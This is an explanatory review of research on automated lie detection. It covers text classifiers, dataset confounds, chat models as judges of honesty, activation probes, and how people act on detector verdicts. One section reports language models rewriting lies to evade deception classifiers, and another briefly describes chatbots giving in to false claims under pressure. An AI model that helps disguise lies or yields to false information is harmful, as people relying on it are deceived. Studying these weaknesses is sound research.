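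All these estimates need some caution. For studies with the least reliable labels, such as those based on readers' impressions, the analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues explain that almost all of those studies used material found online, so the analysis could not separate the effect of poor labels from that of the source. Similar overlaps may distort other figures. Another serious weakness is that only 23.96% of the 6,136 classifiers were tested on an independent dataset, and only about one report in eight used fully verifiable statements.

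### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has reached a ceiling of 70 to 75% accuracy. Trained coders who score transcripts by hand reach about 70%, and interviewers who make lying harder reach 71%. Text classifiers reach nearly the same accuracy, which has barely improved despite 25 years of progress in computing. Perhaps such different methods get similar results because the statements don't contain enough information for anyone to do better.

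The methods agree less closely than these figures suggest. The 71% for interviewing is probably too high, since a later meta-analysis found much lower accuracy. Many studies of manual coding chose their threshold using the same statements they tested it on, which inflates the coders' measured accuracy. The 74.4% averages good and bad classifiers across easy and hard datasets, so it doesn't show what the best method could achieve.

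Mistakes in the labels could also produce an apparent ceiling. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that was right 80.5% of the time would score 74.4%, and a perfect one would score only 90%. Better labels might therefore raise the highest possible score. But in many datasets, the lies also differ from the truths in ways unrelated to lying, which can inflate a classifier's score.

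Fake reviews are the main example and the subject of 41.5% of the reports. About a quarter of the reports use datasets from one family, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can do well on these datasets by learning how paid workers write, without learning anything about lying.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, tested how much a classifier's measured accuracy depends on differences between reviews other than honesty. They asked smartphone owners to review the phones they most liked and disliked, either honestly or by claiming the opposite of what they thought. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected verified-purchase reviews from Amazon and matched them to the participants' reviews by phone and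 rating as far as possible. They could then train classifiers on truthful and deceptive reviews that differed only in honesty, or also in whether the writer owned the phone or where the review came from.

| What separated the fake reviews from the genuine ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty alone | 60–70% |
| Honesty and owning the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty and the source of the review | 84–87% |
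| All three | about 88% |

The ranges reflect separate tests on positive and negative reviews. Taking the genuine reviews from Amazon and the fake ones from paid participants raised accuracy by about 15 to 25 points, although the classifier was no better at recognising dishonesty. Soldner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a classifier could distinguish honest reviews from reviews of products the writers knew nothing about, though not very well. It could not distinguish honest reviews from lies about products the writers did know. Some fake-review detectors may therefore be detecting the writer's unfamiliarity with the product rather than lying.

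### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A classifier that learned general signs of lying should do reasonably well on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. Loconte, Russo and colleagues tested this in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023) with FLAN-T5, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on three collections of statements, in which people wrote honestly or dishonestly about their opinions, their memories (the Hippocorpus stories) or their plans for the coming week. They never used the same participant's opinions in both training and testing, because the model might have recognised the writer's style.

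| Test statements | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the two other kinds | Trained on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Plans | 71.5% | 55.7% | 72.3% |

The model was about as accurate as an untrained person on unfamiliar kinds of lie. One reason is that signs of lying can reverse from one collection of statements to the next. Honest opinions were longer than dishonest ones, averaging 67 words against 51, but honest plans were shorter, averaging 47 words against 54. Honest plans also used more concrete words than false ones, while honest opinions used fewer. Someone who really plans to go swimming can give practical details, while someone with a sincere view on abortion may be weighing abstract principles. A program that learns from opinions to treat shortness as a sign of lying will tend to misclassify honest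 plans as false.

*Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) also reports that training on several English datasets did not help classifiers with another one, partly because features such as word count were linked to lying in some datasets and to truth in others. The main contrary result is from *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017), which used features meant to apply to any product, such as advertising language and sentence complexity. Adding fake reviews from assorted product categories improved detection in health, electronics and films by 10 to 14%. But fake reviews of films and vitamin pills have much the same purpose, so transferring between them is easier than transferring from opinions to memories. Similarly easy transfers may also explain why, in the meta-analysis, testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy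 by only 4.7 points on average.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, take the argument furthest. They suspected that much of the field's success came from quirks in how researchers had collected their data. In their studies, 526 people in Germany and 422 in Britain each chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, such as "Camels store fat in their hump". After confirming that they believed it and explaining why, participants wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite. The researchers told them that the arguments would appear in a public forum and promised a bonus for convincing ones.

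None of the usual verbal cues had a statistically significant connection with lying in these arguments. Classifiers trained on them did little better than chance on new topics. But on the opinion collection from the table above, a fine-tuned model scored close to 0.8 on the average of F1 for lies and F1 for truths, where guessing scores about 0.5. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the opinion collection probably contains patterns that happen to match its labels.

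The experiment is good evidence against a universal verbal sign of lying, but weaker evidence about alibis or invented experiences. Someone who argues that camels store water in their humps doesn't have to make up a memory, so there is no reason to expect the shortage of sights, sounds and places that Reality Monitoring treats as a sign of lying. The task also resembles a debating exercise, and people may feel and write differently when they are trying not to get caught.

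Classifiers generally reach at most 70 to 75% accuracy on lies like the ones they learned from, but nobody has shown that they can't do better. On unfamiliar lies, 70% would be a very good result. Loconte and colleagues want researchers to combine their data into one large multilingual collection and train a general model on it. A first step is *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026), which brings together datasets that researchers previously had to track down one by one. The last column of the FLAN-T5 table gives some reason for optimism, because one model could handle all three kinds of lie once it had seen examples of each, although it would still need examples of any new kind.

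Even a real ceiling on accuracy would apply only to the usual task, in which a program reads one short statement by a stranger. The opinions and plans averaged 50 to 60 words and the memories about 255. If a system could read n independent statements by the same person, combining them would multiply the effect size by √n, as with independent cues. A classifier with 74.4% accuracy has an effect size of about 1.3, so four statements, all lies or all truths, would give 2.6 and an accuracy of 90%. That estimate is too optimistic, because a person whose honest style looks suspicious will look suspicious in all four. But a system that learned how someone normally writes might correct for this, and one that could ask questions or check facts would not have to rely on style.

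### Using AI to disguise a lie

A liar can ask a chatbot to rewrite a false statement before anyone checks it. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4 models rewrite the 262 imagined stories in their Hippocorpus test. When they asked for stories that would seem truthful to people, the accuracy of their fine-tuned classifier fell from 78% to 71%, while the bag-of-words classifier stayed at 64%. They then told the model which ten terms mattered most to the bag-of-words classifier and how honest that classifier had rated each story. The bag-of-words classifier's accuracy dropped to 51%.

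The rewriting worked only against the intended target. Stories rewritten to fool the bag-of-words classifier did not fool people who judged honesty by the amount of detail, and the classifier was still 63% accurate on stories rewritten to fool those people. A liar who doesn't know who or what will judge the statement is therefore at a disadvantage, unless they can experiment.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had online participants and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, rewrite lies to look true to a classifier and truths to look false. The classifier was a fine-tuned language model that was 78% accurate on Hippocorpus, with an AUC of 0.86. Rewrites had to preserve the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length. Participants and Llama had up to ten attempts and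 saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The analysis includes 501 series of attempts, 223 by people and 278 by Llama. It leaves out the 70 human rewrites that independent readers thought fitted the original events least well.

| Attacker | Lies made to look true | Truths made to look false | Classifier's AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 |

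Llama also needed fewer attempts to reach its best version of a lie, 2.4 on average compared with 4.2 for people. Its failure with truths is the main reason the AUC stayed higher. Llama made most lies look honest, but many of them still looked slightly less honest than the truths. An examiner who knew about the rewriting could lower the threshold and catch some of these lies again. Liars could respond by continuing to rewrite after the verdict changed, which the experiment did not allow.

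The classifier's AUC fell by more than the drop from 0.86, which was its AUC on the whole test set. The attackers rewrote only statements that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. It had originally scored every lie among these as more suspicious than every truth, so its AUC on them started at 1.

Pfründer and colleagues think people did well at making truths look false and lies look true because they have a working sense of how lies read, even if they can't describe it. This fits the earlier finding that human judges respond to useful cues they seldom mention. People added words about thinking and removed details of perception to make a truth look false, as Reality Monitoring would predict, and did the reverse to make a lie look true. Llama added detail and removed words about thinking whatever its goal. But people and Llama faced only one classifier, so their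 changes may have exploited its peculiarities, and a newer language model or more detailed instructions might do better than Llama did at making truths look false.

That weakness hardly matters to liars, who want their lies to look true. They may even fool the classifier without trying. When the researchers asked Llama for a single ordinary paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as truths, while only 0.8% of the truths began to look like lies. Asking a chatbot to tidy up a statement could therefore often get a liar past this classifier, with little risk to honest people who do the same. Pfründer and colleagues warn that a translation or summary could have the same effect.

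To see what this could do to a typical detector, suppose a classifier catches 74.4% of lies and wrongly flags 25.6% of truths. If every liar used one ordinary paraphrase and it worked as often as in the experiment, the classifier would catch

0.744 × (1 − 0.354) = 48%

of lies, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 74% to about 61%. If liars could also use the classifier's feedback and succeeded 90.6% of the time, it would catch only 7% of lies. It would then flag honest people more than three times as often as liars.

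Few liars will get ten tries at the detector that judges them, although they might practise on a similar one. The threat from rewriting is greatest for insurance claims, job applications and online reviews, because people can write them in private and revise them as often as they like. Live interviews leave much less opportunity to rewrite, but the closest evidence for them comes from offline experiments, where text classifiers have a predicted accuracy of only 62%.

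## General-purpose AI models as judges of human honesty

Anyone can paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether the writer is lying. The text classifiers described earlier, which had a pooled accuracy of 74.4%, mostly learned from labelled lies similar to the ones they had to judge. A chat model usually has only its general knowledge of how people talk, much like a volunteer in a psychology experiment. Researchers have therefore given chat models and human judges the same statements and asked them the same question.

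### Asking for a verdict

Early chat models labelled statements as true more often than people did. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and models. The people called 59 to 64% of the statements true and were right 50 to 53% of the time, while the models called 67 to 99% true. GPT-4 didn't mention the possibility of lying unless someone asked about it.

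Later tests showed that a model can also be far too suspicious. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. It did best on statements about friends, judging 57.7% correctly and believing 71.7% of the speakers. When people denied cheating in a game, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies it judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths. Telling the model to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student changed how suspicious it was but didn't make it noticeably more accurate.

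It did even worse on longer interviews, which people judge with over 70% accuracy. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, gives the model's accuracy on these as 42.7%, and it fell to 15.9% when lies were as rare as they are in real life. A strong lie bias explains how accuracy can fall so far. If a share b of the statements are lies, then

accuracy = b × (share of lies caught) + (1 − b) × (share of truths believed).

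A judge that correctly identifies 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths is 53% accurate overall when half the statements are lies, but 23% accurate when 5% are lies.

Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 as a fast, cheap model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even models of similar age differ widely. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. When the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was right 74.5% of the time and about equally good at spotting lies and truths. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, called 93% of the reviews true. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent truth bias. With a neutral prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews true, compared with 60% for its V3 model, which answers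 directly.

The 74.5% is less impressive than it looks because these reviews come from one of the datasets in which paid workers wrote the fakes and real customers wrote the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how alike the paid reviews are. The researchers used a program to find the ten labelled reviews most similar to the one a model had to judge, and gave them to the model to use as examples. When the review being judged was fake, about seven of the ten were fake too. A Llama model they fine-tuned classified 92% of the hotel reviews correctly, but only 58% of statements in which people described someone they liked or disliked.

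Chat models might also do badly because they look for the wrong things. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 statements using seven theories of deception. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and denials of cheating. Each prompt summarised one theory's principles, and for half of the 39,200 judgements the model also received six relevant passages from publications about that theory.

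The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. Since the prompts always included the summary, this doesn't show how the models would have done with no theory. The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how often they judged statements to be true. They called 88.1% of the statements true with truth-default theory, but only 32.2% with an approach that looks for checkable details. Truth-default theory produced one of the higher accuracies, 57.9%, but mostly because about 59% of the statements were true. With it, the models detected only 12.8% of the lies, and their balanced accuracy was 51%.

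The models did best when given a theory that treats detail and unexpected complications as signs of honesty. Their balanced accuracy was then about 60%, close to what people achieved when Verschuere and colleagues told them to rely on detail alone. Accuracy varied with the material, and with only the summary of that theory, the models were right about 71% of the time on hotel reviews and 52% on opinions about friends.

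### Adding pictures and sound

Some models can take in video, but so far this has helped very little. Miah and colleagues tested two such models on the trial clips and the Miami University clips described earlier. From the picture alone, the models were right 51 to 52% of the time on the trials and 50% on the Miami clips. Adding the transcript raised this to about 64% on the trials and 50 to 53% on the Miami clips. GPT-4o, which had only the transcripts and a few labelled examples, scored 80% on the trials and 56% on the Miami clips.

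These video models miss much of what happens on screen. One processes two images a second, and the other about 16 per clip. When Miah and colleagues asked for a description of a woman in one of the trial clips, the model's description included "minimal hand gestures", although human coders had recorded complex hand movements. A smaller neural network that the researchers trained for the task, using ten images a second, scored 82% on the trials from the images alone. They think it picked up brief expressions and movements that unrehearsed liars fail to hide. But the same kind of network scored only 54% on the Miami clips, where everyone sat through the same procedure, so on the trials it may have recognised the setting instead.

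The models' explanations suggest that they apply textbook cues too rigidly. They often cited specific details as a sign of honesty, and vagueness or filler words as signs of lying. People are often vague when they complain about someone they know, but Llama 3.1 cited vagueness 16 times on the Miami statements, always as evidence of a lie. In 11 of those cases, the speaker was telling the truth.

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a harder task based on Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide their roles. The models had to label each remark as true, false or neutral, where neutral covers questions, guesses and opinions. GPT-4o labelled 74% of remarks correctly in games between novices and 70% in games between experienced players, but most remarks were neutral. It was right about only 28 to 29% of the remarks that were true or false, and Claude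 3.5 Haiku was right about fewer than 5% of them. These scores are not comparable with a 50% guessing rate, because the models could also answer "neutral".

### Reading the activations instead of the answer

A model may compute something useful about a statement without using it in its answer. The blogger Philosophy bear tested this in *Lie detection and language models* (August 2026), using transcripts from the Miami University collection, where each speaker describes one person they like and one they dislike, both honestly and dishonestly. The human judges, who had watched the videos, were right 51.8% of the time.

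Philosophy bear ran each transcript through Ministral-3-8B, a small model that predicts the next word and isn't trained as an assistant, and recorded its activations. Philosophy bear then used logistic regression to train two probes, one to separate honest from dishonest praise and the other to do the same for criticism. Philosophy bear tested each probe on one eighth of its statements at a time, after training it on the other 140 or so. Researchers use similar probes to look for a model's own lies, but these probes look for lies in human statements that the model processes.

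The table compares the results with other attempts on the same collection. Guessing would score 50% in either column.

| Judge | Single statements | Picking the lie from two statements by one speaker |
|---|---|---|
| People watching the videos | 51.8% | not tested |
| Four chat models with a theory of deception | about 50–54% | not tested |
| GPT-4o with labelled examples | 55.7% | not tested |
| Best fine-tuned text model in Miah and colleagues' tests | 67.9% | not tested |
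| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | not tested | 69.2% |
| Probes on Ministral-3-8B | 74.8% | 87.4% |
| Probes with the speaker's other two statements, labelled | not tested | 94.3% |

The probes correctly classified 238 of 318 single statements (75%). This is a strong result for this collection, but with so few statements, the true accuracy could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. Part of the improvement over the fine-tuned models may come from treating praise and criticism separately.

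The probes on Ministral scored 18 points higher on pairs than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model hundreds of times larger. Philosophy bear takes this to illustrate that a model's activations can contain an answer that the model can't give when asked. That may be right, but the probes were also trained on labelled statements from the same collection. If GPT-5.6 Sol had none, the comparison shows the value of training examples as much as that of activations. GPT-5.6 Sol's 69.2% on pairs is still respectable. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, it corresponds to about 64% on single statements, well above the older chat models' scores.

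The probes' 87.4% on pairs needs similar care, because choosing between a lie and a truth is easier than judging one statement. A detector with 74.8% accuracy on single statements has an effect size of about 1.34, and should pick the lie from a pair

Φ(1.34/√2) = 83%

of the time, even if the two statements come from strangers. The other four points might come from comparing the speaker with themselves, or from luck, since there were only 159 pairs.

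Philosophy bear argues that the paired test imitates a common situation, in which an investigator already has statements by the same person and knows whether they are true. But an investigator with an old, honest statement doesn't know that the new one is a lie, whereas every pair in the test contained exactly one lie. One can estimate how much this matters. Since Φ(1.15) is about 87%, the average gap between a lie and a truth by the same speaker must be about 1.15 times the spread of those gaps. If the new statement may be either true or false, the best threshold lies halfway across the gap, and the accuracy is

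Φ(1.15/2) = 72%.

Averaging many old, honest statements would raise the figure to Φ(1.15/√2), or 79%. If these assumptions hold, knowing how someone normally talks would add a few points to the 74.8% for single statements, but having only one old statement for comparison would not help.

The 94.3% result is the least secure. To judge a speaker's two favourable descriptions, this version also used the same speaker's unfavourable ones and their labels, and vice versa. Philosophy bear warns that information about the right answers may have leaked into the method, and calls the result provisional.

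The design of the collection could let a program find lies without knowing anything about how people talk when they lie. Suppose a speaker likes her brother and dislikes her manager. Her honest criticism and her false praise are both about the manager, so a program that already knows which of her criticisms is honest can find the false praise by picking the favourable description that is also about a manager. The probes may not have worked this way, but a high score can't rule it out.

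Philosophy bear also found that the probes probably don't detect lying as such. If they did, the pattern of activations that marks false praise should also mark false criticism, but the two patterns were unrelated or slightly opposite. This makes sense if the probes respond to the speaker's real feelings. Someone giving false praise secretly dislikes the person they are praising, while someone giving false criticism secretly likes the person they are criticising. Signs of dislike therefore suggest that praise is a lie but that criticism is honest.

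A method that works this way would not help detect most false alibis or invented expenses. It might still show an employer which staff privately dislike their manager, which helps explain why Philosophy bear calls the findings "very bad". No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A convincing replication would use new speakers, hold out all statements by any speaker in the test, and include lies unrelated to liking or disliking anyone.

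### What a chatbot could know that a stranger doesn't

Nearly all these tests give the model a short statement by a stranger. Markowitz and Levine point out that this rules out evidence and confessions, which they regard as the two best ways to detect deception. A chatbot that someone uses every day might remember what they said last month, look things up while they talk, choose its next question and compare that person with millions of other users. These possibilities are the main argument for a large AI advantage, but researchers have tested them much less than judgments of single statements.

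The direct evidence that personal history helps is thin. Human judges were only slightly more accurate about speakers they had seen before. The estimate from the Miami pairs also suggests a modest gain. The earlier work Philosophy bear found on comparing speakers with themselves all relied on human raters. An ordinary chat history also doesn't label which of the user's old messages were honest, so a program could learn the user's habits without learning how the user lies.

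Memory may be more useful for finding contradictions. A chatbot can notice that a man called himself an only child in March and mentioned a sister in June, even if it knows nothing about his style. Kang and colleagues built a similar system for Werewolf. It keeps a file of what each player has claimed, heard and done, which the model consults before judging each new remark. They report that the file improved the model's judgements, as did a separate procedure that makes the model describe the speaker's face, gestures and voice first. But Werewolf has fixed roles and rules, so a contradiction there is stronger evidence of lying than it is in ordinary life, where the man might have meant a half-sister or learned about his sister after March.

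Checking facts is the most obvious advantage of AI models, because it doesn't depend on the speaker's behaviour. People also tend to discover real lies through outside evidence, but often only after days or weeks. A chatbot with access to the right records could do some of this checking in seconds. How much it could check depends on the records. The web may show whether a restaurant was open on Sunday, but not whether a particular customer felt ill on Monday. An employer's chatbot that can read calendars, door logs and expense receipts could check much more about the staff than a public one.

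A chatbot that gives in under pressure is a poor check on liars even if it can find the facts, because a determined liar will repeat the lie and invent support for it. *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (Evans, 2026) describes a test that Ashique KhudaBukhsh and his students based on the game two truths and a lie. They wanted to see how easily five models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would give in to false information.

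A fact-check can show that a statement is false, but not that the speaker lied. Suppose a tenant tells a landlord's chatbot that a power cut on Tuesday ruined the food in the freezer, but the electricity company has no record of one. The tenant may have invented the story, mixed up the days, or mistaken a blown fuse for a power cut. Knowing that there was no power cut may be enough for the landlord to decide about compensation, but to conclude that the tenant lied, the landlord needs to know what the tenant believed.

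In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to label 29,480 clips from films and Werewolf games. For each clip, the agents worked out the facts, what the speaker knew at that moment, what a truthful answer would have to include, and how the actual answer compared. The agents had the whole recording and an independent source, such as the screenplay or the list of players' roles. The models being tested get only the clip, which lasts at most 12 seconds. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that different situations can produce similar clips, so even an excellent judge of behaviour could not always tell from the clip what the speaker was doing.

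Fact-checking alone would also miss much of the deception in their collection, because a partial answer may contain nothing false. Speakers fabricated something in 10% of the clips, denied or reversed a challenge in another 12%, withheld part of the truth in 18%, and dodged the question in another 18%. The clips come from scripts and a game about deceiving people, so these proportions don't show how often people do these things in everyday life. Research on text has mostly ignored partial answers, and 64% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed dealt with fabrication.

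Asking questions could expose some of what people leave out. In the small experiments described earlier, human interviewers did much better when they withheld their evidence until the suspect had committed to a story, and a chatbot could presumably do the same. It could also plan questions around the available records, remember every earlier answer and continue without tiring. But none of the tests in this section let the model choose the questions, so its skill as an interviewer is still conjecture. Good questions also aren't enough if the model misjudges the answers. On the longer interviews, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance, while people using the same answers could be right more than 70% of the time. A newer model might well do better, but it would have to be tested on both liars and honest people, since hard questioning can also make an honest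 person sound evasive.

Comparing many conversations is the most speculative advantage. A company that runs a popular chatbot could notice that 40 customers had described the same broken suitcase in nearly the same words. It might also learn how excuses, boasts and false claims usually differ from honest messages in each setting. The experiments with FLAN-T5 offer some support for this, because one model could detect three kinds of lie after training on examples of each. Training on a huge and varied set of conversations could extend this to many more.

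The company would still need to know which messages were lies. Some lies are eventually exposed, for example when a courier's photograph shows the customer holding a parcel they reported missing. A program trained on those cases would learn mainly about liars who get caught. If the company also labelled every unchallenged claim as true, it would train the program to classify undetected lies as honest.

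## When one side has an AI lie detector

A person with an AI lie detector still has to decide whether to act on its results. An accurate detector doesn't help if they ignore it, and they may accuse more honest people than before if they trust a poor one. Researchers have tested how people use such advice, mostly with written statements and classifiers of roughly average accuracy.

### Buying an accusation

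In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues had 986 people each write a true and a false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for a convincing lie. They trained a classifier on these statements, and it was right about 66.9% of those it had not seen. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, earning £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money.

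A quarter of the judges worked alone, a quarter always saw the classifier's verdict, and a quarter could buy it for £0.05. The remaining quarter had the same offer, but anyone who tried to buy the verdict learned that it was unavailable and got a refund.

Judges working alone accused 19% of the authors. When judges could buy an AI lie detector's verdict, 31% did, and the overall accusation rate rose to 32%. Buyers followed 88% of the verdicts they received. Of the buyers who received a "lie" verdict, 85% accused the author, compared with 40% of the judges who were shown a "lie" verdict without asking for it.

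This 40% is about what one would expect if the judges who would have bought the verdict followed it and everyone else ignored it. With 30% of judges accusing at the buyers' rate and 70% at the usual rate of about 20%, the share making an accusation would be

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 39.5%.

Most of the increase seems to come from the verdict itself rather than from buyers being more suspicious people. Among judges whose purchase was blocked, 28% made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who hadn't tried to buy, and this difference was not statistically significant.

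Combining the accusation rates with the share of accusations that were right shows who faced the extra accusations.

| Who judged | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 16% | 23% | 46.5% |
| People who always saw the verdict | 37% | 24% | 56.5% |
| People who could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% | 50.8% |
| Classifier alone | 81% | 47% | 66.9% |

Judges who always saw the classifier's verdict caught more than twice as many lies as judges working alone, and accused only slightly more of the honest authors. When judges had to buy the verdict, they caught nearly as many lies but wrongly accused 79 of 255 honest authors, up from 58. Chance may explain part of that increase. The classifier alone would have accused almost half the honest authors, so the judges' reluctance to follow it protected many of them.

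The classifier's verdict was barely worth its £0.05 price. With £0.50 at stake, buying it makes sense only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Buyers were right 58.1% of the time and non-buyers 47.4%, a difference of 10.7 points. Judges were more likely to buy if they thought the classifier was better than the average person or better than themselves. Those who said they would feel guiltier about a false accusation were not clearly more or less likely to buy. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a detector may also let people shift the blame for an accusation onto a machine, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

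### Overruling the machine

People might improve on a classifier by noticing things it can't detect. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. A person who knows London would spot this mistake, which a program that counts types of words would miss.

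To test this, they collected 1,640 true and false statements about people's plans for the coming week, and trained a classifier that was 69% accurate on new ones. Human judges then rated statements on a scale from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For some judges, the slider started at the neutral midpoint. For others, it started at the classifier's score, and they could move it either freely or by at most 10 points.

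| Who judged | Lies caught | Truths believed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% | 0.52 |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 25% | 76% | 51% | 0.49 |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Classifier alone | 76% | 60% | 69% | 0.75 |

People who could overrule the classifier did no better than people who never saw its scores. Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute this to truth bias, but a general leaning towards "true" can't be the whole explanation, because the judges moved lies towards "true" almost twice as far as truths. If they had moved every score the same distance, the statements would have stayed in the same order and the AUC would still have been 0.75. Their verdicts matched the classifier's only 47% of the time, the same as for judges who hadn't seen its scores, so they seem to have made almost no use of it. On the 180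 statements that the classifier found hardest, they were 55% accurate and the classifier was 62% accurate.

These judges didn't know how accurate the classifier was. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about subjects such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, along with a fictitious AI's verdict on each statement and its level of confidence. They told half the participants that the AI was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate, and arranged its verdicts to match.

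People using the 89% AI were less accurate than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.90. With the weak AI, people's AUC was 0.57, not significantly different from the AI's 0.54. On a 100-point scale, participants adjusted the AI's "lie" verdicts by an average of 19 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts by only 5 points towards "lie". They made the largest adjustments to the most confident "lie" verdicts, especially those from the weak AI.

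The finding about confidence is less damning than it sounds, because anyone who avoids the ends of a scale will move further from a score of 95 than from one of 55. Confidence was also random in this experiment, so more confident verdicts were no more likely to be right, and people lost no accuracy by discounting confidence. They lost accuracy because they reversed verdicts that were usually right. Participants who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart further from its verdicts. But nobody earned anything for being right, so some may have preferred to trust their own impressions.

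The order in which people receive information also matters. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly decide whether to split a prize or try to steal it. Almost all of them promise to split, but 46% steal. A program that analysed faces, voices and words, along with details such as age and the size of the prize, predicted 65.6% of the decisions correctly, compared with 53.5% for people.

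The researchers then flagged a few clips as showing someone very likely to steal or very likely to split. The table shows how likely viewers thought these contestants were to steal.

| When viewers saw the flag | Flagged as likely to split | Flagged as likely to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 44% |
| After the clip | 36% | 53% |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% |

Only flags shown before the clip made viewers significantly more accurate. People seem to trust an impression they have already formed more than the program's advice, which may help explain why judges in other experiments overruled a classifier after reading a statement. But early flags can still be unfair. Older contestants stole less often, and the program used age in its predictions, so a young contestant who sincerely promised to split could look suspicious partly because other young people had stolen.

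### A bargaining example

A lie detector can move money from one side of a negotiation to the other. *Lie Against AI* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a game where sellers knew something that buyers didn't and could sometimes earn more by lying about it. Buyers talked to sellers by video and were poor at spotting their lies. Being on camera doesn't seem to have made sellers more honest, since an earlier paper by Bershadskyy, Fiedler and colleagues found the same lying behaviour on video as in the original version of the game.

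The researchers used the videos to train a lie detector that could work during the experiment. They let buyers pay for ways to find out what the seller knew, including the detector, but few did. Bershadskyy and colleagues consider overconfidence and distrust of algorithms as possible reasons. A simpler possibility is that a moderately accurate detector isn't worth much to a buyer.

For example, suppose a buyer values a used piano at 100 and can make only one offer. The seller will accept any offer that meets their minimum, which is equally likely to be 70 or 80. Every seller claims a minimum of 80, so half are lying.

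An offer of 80 always succeeds and leaves the buyer with a gain of 20. An offer of 70 would bring a gain of 30, but only if the seller's minimum is 70. If p is the probability of that, the lower offer is better when

30p > 20, or p > 2/3.

Without any help, p is 1/2, so the buyer offers 80.

A detector is useful to this buyer only if a flag raises p above two thirds. An accusation from an average human judge raises it only to about 55%. Even the classifier that von Schenk and colleagues trained would leave the offer unchanged, because only 63% of its flags were right. A detector that is right 74.4% of the time on both lies and truths, the average for text classifiers, raises p to 74.4%. The buyer should then offer 70 after a flag and 80 otherwise, for an average gain of

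0.5 × 0.744 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 ≈ 21.2.

| | No detector | Detector right 74.4% of the time | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average gain | 20 | 21.2 | 25 |
| Average gain of a seller whose minimum is 70 | 10 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Honest sellers who lose the sale | none | 25.6% | none |

With the detector, the buyer gains about 1.2 per negotiation, while sellers lose an average of 3.7. Neither side gets the difference, because some honest sellers refuse an offer of 70 and no sale takes place. Those sellers lose no money in this example, because a price of 80 would only just have been acceptable to them, but a real seller might have needed the sale. Sellers still have a reason to lie, since one who admitted to a minimum of 70 would be offered 70 and gain nothing.

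The result depends on how common the lie is. If only a quarter of sellers had a minimum of 70, the same detector's flag would raise p to 49%, and the buyer would do best to ignore it. Real buyers can also make a second offer. An honest seller who refused 70 might still get 80, but liars could learn to refuse the first offer too.

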